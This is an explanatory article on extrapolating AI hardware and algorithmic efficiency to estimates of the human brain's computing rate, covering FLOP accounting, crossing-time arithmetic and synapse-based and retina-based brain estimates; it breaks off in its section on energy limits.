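# Extrapolating AI compute to the throughput of the human brain: hardware growth and algorithmic efficiency

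## What a brain-parity projection calculates

A brain-parity projection forecasts when a computer, or a fixed sum of money spent on computers, will perform enough operations per second to do what a human brain does. The forecaster estimates the rate needed, often near 10^16, and extends past growth in computing speed from a present-day machine until it reaches that rate. Many projections also account for better software, since later programs can do more with each operation. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote classic versions. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) notes that both men accepted the basic objection to the method, which is that a fast enough machine still needs the right software, and that software might be very hard to create.

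The calculation is one line of arithmetic. Most mistakes come from its inputs, because people use "compute" to mean several different things.

### Amounts and speeds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assignments, which only store a value. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts that pair as two operations; counting it as one gives half the figure.

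FLOP (floating-point operations) measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its speed. The two are easy to confuse in print because the industry writes FLOPS for the speed, many papers write FLOPs for the amount, and "compute" can mean either.

Forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. A factor of 1,000 is three OOM. Hardware makers use prefixes, so a teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOPS is 10^15 and an exaFLOPS is 10^18.

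### What a chip's rating means

A chip's rated speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses to hold each number. The chip maker NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU, its current processor for AI work, at 33 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion with 16-bit, 17,500 trillion with 8-bit and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit. The highest rating is about 1,000 times the lowest. Carlsmith's definition of an operation doesn't specify a precision, so a forecaster comparing a chip with a brain has to choose one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes 16-bit as the publicly known industry standard for training AI models. A common yardstick, the H100-equivalent, is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip at 16-bit precision, about 10^15 FLOP/s.

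Even at a fixed precision, a chip's advertised speed can be double its rated speed for ordinary calculations. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. This "sparse" rating applies when half of a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. The rating for ordinary "dense" calculations is about 990 trillion FLOP/s.

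These are all peak figures, which processors almost never reach in practice. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested single processors from two supercomputers on multiplying large matrices, which is close to the easiest job for a processor. The one from Perlmutter reached 90% of its advertised peak and the one from Frontier 65%. Real training reaches a smaller share because chips wait for data and some calculations have to follow others in order. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s out of each H100 when training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of them. That is 38% to 43% of peak, a share called model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Erben and colleagues put the usual MFU in language-model training at 20% to 60%.

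When a finished model writes text, the gap can be much wider. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, uses a simple rule to explain why:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the peak rate, B is the number of bytes per second the chip can fetch from memory, and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte. An H100 fetches 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs roughly 295 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip fetches every parameter for each new token (a word or a piece of one), at two bytes apiece in 16-bit format, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, or about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of the peak. Serving many users together raises the number of operations per byte for most of the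 calculation, but attention, the step that uses the earlier text, stays limited by memory however many users share the chip.

### Training takes a total, running takes a rate

Training a model takes a fixed total of FLOP, which the developer can run quickly on many chips or slowly on few. Running the finished model, called inference, continues for as long as people use it, so FLOP/s is the natural measure. Erben and colleagues give rules of thumb for both. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters active for that token. Training takes three times as much per token, so training on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP.

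According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam, from the company Reflection, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining, the first stage of training, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Producing 100 tokens per second takes about 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s by the 2N rule. A machine that sustained 10^16 FLOP/s could produce about 2,000 such streams of text at once, if it had enough memory, but it would need more than ten years to repeat the pretraining.

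A brain estimate is a rate, so it concerns the compute needed to run a system. Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. He compares this to working out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. That number is neither the minimum nor "the equivalent" of the steel. The estimate also leaves out memory, memory bandwidth and training, which involves running a system a great many times. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games.

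A machine's computing rate also doesn't determine what it can do. Beam handles coding and reasoning work on about one two-thousandth of 10^16 FLOP/s, while a supercomputer running at the full 10^16 FLOP/s could do none of that work without such a model.

### Effective compute

Suppose a new training method brings a model to the same level of performance as the old method with a third of the compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method is then worth 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. The general form is

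E = A × C

where C is physical compute, A is the algorithmic efficiency gain and E is effective compute. In the example A is 3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the same definition in an essay on software progress, and counts better data as well as better algorithms towards the gain. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, as in an illustration from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), effective compute doubles every year even when nobody buys a new chip.

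The multiplier A equals 1 in a chosen reference year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a model's parameters N by exp(α(Y − Y0)) and its data D by exp(β(Y − Y0)), where Y is the current year, Y0 is the reference year, and α and β are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6ND × exp((α + β)(Y − Y0)), where the exponential is A. A figure for effective compute is therefore incomplete without its Y0, just as a price in real dollars is incomplete without its base year.

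It also needs a reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. For these, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the choice of baseline can determine whether progress looks enormous or absent. A can be given as a single number only if the new method reduces compute by the same factor at every scale.

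Researchers estimated the algorithmic efficiency multiplier A for total training compute, but brain-parity projections multiply hardware FLOP/s by it to get effective FLOP/s. This assumes that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model, by a similar factor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites evidence of similar gains in inference, though that evidence covers less than a decade.

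The target is the harder problem because Carlsmith's estimates already assume "the right software". A forecaster who compares them with effective FLOP/s may therefore be counting software twice, once in the target and once in the machine. The comparison is valid only if the target means "this many FLOP/s would suffice with the software of the reference year", and counting synapses cannot establish that. Epoch AI's model for forecasting transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) avoids the mismatch by comparing two total amounts of compute, both stated in terms of 2023 algorithms.

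### Growth rates and the crossing time

Authors report growth in three forms. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

OOM per year = log10(g)

doubling time in years = 0.301 / (OOM per year)

The 0.301 is log10(2).

| Yearly factor | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 20.5 months |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

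A percentage is one more disguise: growth of 50% a year is a factor of 1.5.

When two trends combine, their yearly factors multiply and their OOM per year add. The inverses of their doubling times also add, as Ho and colleagues show for parameters and data. If hardware doubles every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency every 12, then 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, so the product doubles every 8 months. OOM per year is convenient for projections because the combined rate is a simple sum. For instance, Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which is the same as adding 0.18, 0.40 and 0.48 to get about 1.05 OOM.

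Let h be the growth of hardware and a the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in OOM per year. After t years the machine's level is its present level times 10^((h + a)t). Setting that equal to the target and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = log10(target / present level) / (h + a)

As a hypothetical example, if the target is 1,000 times the present level, h is 0.2 and a is 0.3, then t is 3 / 0.5, or 6 years. Without algorithmic gains, t is 3 / 0.2, or 15 years. A negative t means the machine has already passed the target. If the reference year is in the past, the present level must include the efficiency gained since then.

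The formula also shows which errors matter most. At a combined growth rate of 0.5 OOM per year, using peak throughput when actual utilisation is 40% shifts the projected date by about ten months. Using a Rubin GPU's 4-bit throughput when the comparison requires 16-bit shifts it by almost two years, and an error of a factor of 100 in the target shifts it by four years.

### Naming the machine

The choice of machine can matter more than all of these. A Rubin GPU is rated at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a rack of 72 at 2.9 × 10^17, and a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 at 1.6 × 10^20. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 5.6 OOM more than the single chip, or eleven years of growth at the made-up rate above. A forecast that computers will match the brain in a given year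 is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether the computer is one chip, a 1,000-dollar machine or the largest data centre in the world.

The growth rate in the formula also depends on the machine. For a 1,000-dollar computer, the relevant trend is price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. The computing speed of the largest data centre grows faster than that because its owners also spend more each year. The trend in training compute is steep and well documented, but it tracks the total number of operations in a training run. Epoch AI attributes part of its growth to longer runs, which do not make a machine faster.

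A forecaster therefore has a series of choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. The target: which brain estimate, in FLOP/s, and what software it assumes.
2. The machine, or the budget, that has to reach it.
3. The precision of the arithmetic, and whether to count peak or achieved throughput.
4. The machine's present level on those terms, with the year of the measurement.
5. The growth rate of hardware for that machine, from a series that measures a rate.
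6. Whether to credit better algorithms at all and, if so, from what reference year, against what reference algorithm and at what pace.
7. How long each trend can last. Epoch AI's model of transformative AI lets algorithmic gains level off and caps spending on a training run at a share of the world economy.
8. Whether to give one date or a spread. The same model draws its uncertain inputs from ranges, repeats the calculation many times and reports the share of runs that cross the threshold by each year.

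## Estimating the brain's throughput from synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing rate is to count the signals that pass between its neurons and assign each signal a number of FLOP. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which estimates usually round to 10^11. A neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive most of its input, and a long fibre called the axon that carries its output. When the voltage across the neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike runs down the axon to many endings, each of which meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. There the spike can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The typical size of that change is the synapse's weight.

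Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this approach the mechanistic method, and it is one of four that he tries. He concentrates on signals between cells because a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. For the signals at synapses, the formula is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per arriving spike

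### The three factors

Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

The brain's energy supply keeps the average firing rate well below the roughly 100 spikes per second used in several older estimates, although some neurons can fire faster than that. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose inputs that all lowered the estimated energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to find the active cells, and one estimate for the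 visual cortex of cats is that over 90% of neurons are nearly silent. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, but adds that the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10.

The computation needed for each arriving spike depends on how much biology a model has to include. In the simplest model, the spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since one study of synapse sizes found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse. Precision affects the comparison with machines because a Rubin GPU's 8-bit rating is more than four times its 16-bit rating. Carlsmith's high-end figure is 100 FLOP per spike. It includes the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for whatever else the simple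 model leaves out.

### Two multiplications

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| High inputs | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Starting from the low inputs, raising only the synapse count or only the firing rate to its high value increases the answer to 10^14. Raising only the compute per spike increases it to 10^15, so this factor accounts for half of the four orders of magnitude between the rows. It is also the hardest to measure, since it depends on what a working model of the brain would need.

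On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is 10^15. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached the older, more familiar figure of 10^16 in 1989 by multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second and counting each as one operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still uses 10^16 as its central value, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Ten spikes per second is at least ten times too fast by Carlsmith's estimate, but 10^16 is still within his range. For example, 10^15 synapses each receiving one spike per second, at 10 FLOP per spike, also gives 10^16.

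The formula's assumption that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives matters more than any of its three factors. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and 1 FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the estimate from counting spikes. Carlsmith counts spikes because a synapse whose weight is not changing has nothing to compute between them. At least one large simulation has updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

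Current chips are bad at exploiting those silences. A synapse that receives one spike per second is idle in 999 of every 1,000 steps, at irregular times, while the H100's sparse mode skips only half of the values, in a regular pattern. Arithmetic also may not be the main constraint. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

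### Firing decisions and learning

A neuron also has to turn its inputs into a decision to fire or stay silent. There are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor expense. But a model may have to compute the decision at every time step, and that makes up the difference. Carlsmith compares several models:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
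|---|---|---|
| ReLU, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

A ReLU, a simple unit used in many artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the flow of ions through channels in the neuron's membrane.

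Carlsmith uses the ReLU as his low end and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which he thinks is more than enough, as his high end. His main evidence is that simpler models predict spikes fairly well. One reproduced 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. For real pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that were predictable. These tests are seriously limited because experimenters usually inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

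The brain also learns, mainly by changing the weights of its synapses, so a model that performs all of the brain's tasks has to learn too. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, so Carlsmith considers how much compute several candidates would need. Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps keep new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that it needs 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one number per synapse.

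Some of the changes involved in learning are too rare to require much computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that learning might require more, because the brain may also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

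Synaptic signals, firing decisions and learning thus each come to at most 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding these upper bounds would give 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith keeps the overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the extra precision. The agreement between the three ranges is weak evidence because he started from 1 FLOP per spike and checked how much a margin of 10 or 100 times would cover, rather than deriving each range independently.

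### How much dendrites add

The best-developed argument for a higher figure concerns dendrites. They can produce spikes of their own, but the simplest models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites and AI, describes the two groups of dendrites on a pyramidal neuron as separate compartments that receive different inputs and combine them differently.

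Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why computation in dendrites might add little to the FLOP count. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch processes only its own share of the inputs. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it has ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to only 1,120. A neuron can't have more branches than inputs, so in this example the FLOP count can grow by a factor of about eleven at most.

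Carlsmith points out that this argument assumes every input already uses 1 FLOP at every time step. If an estimate counts only arriving spikes, a neuron with 1,000 inputs at one spike per second handles about one spike per millisecond. A hundred branches that each compute something every millisecond would then raise the required compute a hundredfold or more. The low estimates would therefore increase the most if dendrites turn out to matter.

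The highest figure in the table comes from an attempt to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 paper, written with Idan Segev and Michael London, that trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a cortical pyramidal neuron. Predicting the neuron's spikes to the millisecond took a network of five to eight layers. The difficulty came mainly from the interaction between the shape of the dendrites and NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. Without those receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

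Carlsmith calculated from an earlier version of the paper that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per millisecond. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, or 20,000 times the top of his range. He gave the result limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated neuron with a smaller network whose design is closer to the biology. It keeps a small set of internal values that fade over time, much as charge does in a real cell. With about 53,000 parameters, it predicted spikes about as well as the earlier network did with 10 million. A second version, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

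The earlier network used each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. If the smaller networks do the same, their parameter counts imply roughly 1.6 × 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, or between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. That is probably too high, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs. Counting only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex gives between 2 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. On this evidence, imitating the dendrites would put the estimate above Carlsmith's range by a factor of 2 to 20, instead of 20,000.

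Human neurons may be harder to imitate than the ones in these experiments. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares representative human and rat neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Networks of the same size predicted the human neuron less accurately at every depth tested. One likely reason is that human neurons are larger. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a human neuron in these layers has 11.6 millimetres of dendrite on average, against 5.5 in rodents. *Of mice and men* also links the shape of human dendrites to more complex networks, even though human neurons are less densely packed. None of this research estimates the FLOP needed to imitate a human neuron. If that number grew in proportion to dendrite length, the correction would be a factor of about two, which is small next to the other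 uncertainties.

Matching the brain's performance may also not require imitating each of its neurons, since engineers can choose how complex to make each artificial one. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares networks of simple artificial neurons with networks of branching ones that use the same amount of computation. A layer of eight simple neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections, as does a layer of four neurons that each have four branches with four inputs per branch. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) applies the same idea to the neurons that Spieler and colleagues designed, dividing a fixed number of parameters among either many simple neurons or fewer complex ones.

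### Chemical signals, glia and finer detail

Neurons also communicate through slower chemical signals, such as neuropeptides, which drift through the space between cells and can change how whole groups of neurons respond. Carlsmith accepts that these signals matter to behaviour but doubts that modelling them takes much computation. A neuron may fire about 400 times before one of its endings releases a single packet of neuropeptide, which then reaches many cells at once. A model could represent this with a few slowly changing numbers per region. The argument is weaker if many different chemicals interact inside each cell, because the model would then have to track all of them.

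Glia, the brain's other cells, may also add to the brain's computation. Scientists long regarded them as support for neurons, but in zebrafish a type called astrocytes keeps track of failed actions and prompts the animal to change its behaviour. Textbooks used to give ten glia for every neuron, but better counts put the ratio at about one to one. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including glia would roughly double the estimate. They probably need less, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. This is uncertain mainly because a single human astrocyte may be in contact with around two million synapses.

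Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, are thought to be much rarer than chemical ones, but a model may need to update them every millisecond. At that rate, one electrical synapse takes as much compute as 1,000 chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. Carlsmith leaves them out mostly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, which is a weaker reason than a count of them would be.

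A brain model has no natural limit on how much detail it could include. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details matter. Much of the disagreement among experts comes from whether they start with a simple model and want evidence before adding detail, or start with the full biology and want evidence before removing any.

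A complete working model of even a small brain would help to settle this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations that reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but such models still lack much of the data they need. Because the obstacle is missing data rather than computing power, the slow progress is poor evidence that neurons need a lot of computing power.

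### Dettmers's estimate of 10^21

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's throughput at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil's estimate, which he thought relied on outdated neuroscience.

Dettmers treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial network then standard for recognising images. These networks slide a grid of weights, called a filter, over their input. He compares dendritic spikes to a step in these networks that keeps only the strongest signals, and he sizes the filters by the number of dendrites, their branches and five time steps. The filter is 3 × 4 × 5 for a granule cell, the most common neuron in the cerebellum, and about 10 × 1,000 × 5 for a Purkinje cell, a much larger neuron that collects the granule cells' output. He assumes 50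 billion granule cells and 100 million Purkinje cells with about 100,000 synapses each, and concludes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing.

Dettmers's total is high because he assigns a lot of work to each cell and assumes the cell does it often, not because he counts more synapses. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of Carlsmith's low figure. Dividing his total by that number gives roughly 10^8 operations per second for each synapse, compared with 100 in Carlsmith's high case. He puts the average firing rate at about 200 spikes per second, over 100 times what Lennie's energy calculation allows.

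He calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, electrical synapses and the chemistry inside cells. But it is a lower bound only if the brain needs the operations he counts, and a convolutional network that resembles a neuron may be a wasteful way to reproduce one. Beniaguev and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, and Spieler and colleagues matched it with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The cerebellum's share is doubtful too, since the cerebellum makes up about 10% of the brain's mass and, by Carlsmith's estimate, uses less than 10% of its energy.

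Multiplying the compute of the 2021 network by the number of neurons in the brain gives a similar total, 2 × 10^21, but this is not independent support because both calculations assign a compute-intensive convolutional network to each neuron. They also place the computing in different parts of the brain, since Dettmers puts nearly all of it in the cerebellum and the 2021 network imitates a neuron from the cortex.

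### The case for lower figures

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive overall. One is that neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by having many of them represent the same thing. At some synapses, for example, an arriving spike releases neurotransmitter less than 10% of the time. A computer doesn't have this problem, so it might need only one copy. Recordings also suggest redundancy, since about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

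That could reduce the estimate a great deal, but the recordings do not show by how much. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may use only a few of the patterns a network can produce. Ten variables can also take a lot of computation if each depends on the others in a complicated way. Some of the apparent noise may also be useful. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in complex ways.

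Sparse firing is another reason for a lower estimate. Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second is already close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and the true average could be lower still if most neurons rarely fire. But less firing reduces only the compute needed for signals at synapses. A model that checks every neuron at each time step does so even when nothing fires, and those checks alone take 10^13 FLOP/s with the least compute-intensive neuron model in the table. Going below that would require a model that checks less often. Paul Christiano, another adviser to the project, suggested one that collects a neuron's inputs over many steps and then computes all of its spikes for that period together.

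Leaving out parts of the brain, as some people have suggested, would reduce the required computation by only a small factor. Removing the cerebellum would eliminate 80% of the neurons and cut the computation for firing decisions by a factor of five. The computation for synaptic signals may fall by less, because most cells in the cerebellum have few synapses. The target is also a machine that can do everything the brain does. Some reports describe only mild effects on intelligence in the few people born without a cerebellum, but others born without one have serious problems with movement or thinking.

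A comparison with a computer chip shows how far this method could overestimate the brain's throughput. NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, because a single floating-point operation takes many transistors. If synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic units, Carlsmith's range could be too high by a similar factor. But neuroscientists don't understand synapses the way engineers understand the V100's transistors, and a synapse could also turn out to do the work of more than a few operations.

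## Checking the brain estimate and choosing a target

Counting synapses is a risky way to estimate the brain's computation because nobody knows how much each synapse does. Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, starts with a region of the brain whose task computers can already perform. The forecaster measures how much computation the programs need for that task, then multiplies by the size of the whole brain relative to that region. The brain's energy use and the speed at which it moves information provide two more checks.

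### Scaling up from the retina

The usual starting point is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well. About a million of its cells, the ganglion cells, send axons to the brain through the optic nerve. Each one reports on a small patch of the image, mainly on differences in light between neighbouring points or from one moment to the next. These differences mark edges and movement, which robot vision programs also detect. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, used such programs to put a number on the retina's work:

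1. One edge or motion detection takes a program about 100 computer instructions.
2. A million detections, one for each ganglion cell, take 10^8 instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

The aim here is to match behaviour. Moravec rates each animal or machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic what it does.

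Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, did a similar calculation with other inputs. He assumed that each ganglion cell does 100 computations per second and that each computation takes 100 additions. This gives 10^10 operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. But he scaled up by the number of nerve cells, with 10^8 in the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 in the brain. That ratio of 100 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, his method gives about 10^13.

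Scaling from the retina to the brain is the least certain step in the estimate. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by neuron count and got 10^13 operations per second. Carlsmith compares several ratios: the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Even the ratio of their masses is uncertain by a factor of about 20, because two sources give retinal masses of 0.02 and 0.4 grams. If the retina performs 10^9 operations per second, these ratios imply 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

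Moravec preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by neuron count, objecting that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume. Under either method, it remains unclear whether an average piece of brain does more computing than a piece of retina. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections, which suggests that the brain needs more computation per cell. Moravec argued instead that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into most tissue because vision is so important to survival.

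Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and signals when something it predicted fails to appear. Newer models are meant to capture all of this by predicting the spikes of ganglion cells. Carlsmith estimates that two such neural networks, from 2017 and 2019, imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling that up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

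He treats this as weak evidence, since the estimate from the 2019 network depends on how many cells share it. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell, but predicting more cells enlarges only its last layer. If 2,500 cells share the network, each accounts for about 10^7 FLOP/s. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share it, each accounts for about 2 × 10^9, and the estimate for the brain rises 200-fold. Nobody has shown that the network has to be that large. As with the networks that imitate single cortical neurons, reproducing a cell's exact spikes may take far more computation than performing the cell's function.

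### Scaling up from other skills

Another way to estimate the brain's compute starts from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. Scaling this figure up to the whole brain requires an estimate of how much of the brain the program replaces.

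Carlsmith's middle case assumes that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, that it devotes 1% of its capacity to this kind of recognition, and that a program as robust as human vision would need 100 times the compute of EfficientNet-B2. On these assumptions, matching 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain takes 10^12 FLOP/s, so matching all of it would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he made up some of these inputs, and he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the choice of task, since a related program that both recognizes and locates the objects in an image uses 300 times as many FLOP.

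The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019. Machine speech recognition took about 10^9 FLOP/s, and he assumed that the brain uses more than 0.1% of its capacity for the same task, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Machine translation of one sentence per second took 10^11 FLOP/s, and he equated this with 1% of the brain's capacity, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's capacity.

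These functional estimates have an advantage over synapse counts when a projection also credits better software, because they start from real programs and so have a reference year for software efficiency. Moravec's figure of 10^14 assumes code as efficient as the robot vision code of the 1990s, and more efficient code would lower it. However, he measured software for only one skill and assumed equally efficient software for all the others, most of which no program could perform at the time.

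### What the brain's energy allows

Physics gives a ceiling that does not depend on knowing how neurons compute. In 1961 Rolf Landauer stated that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives it as

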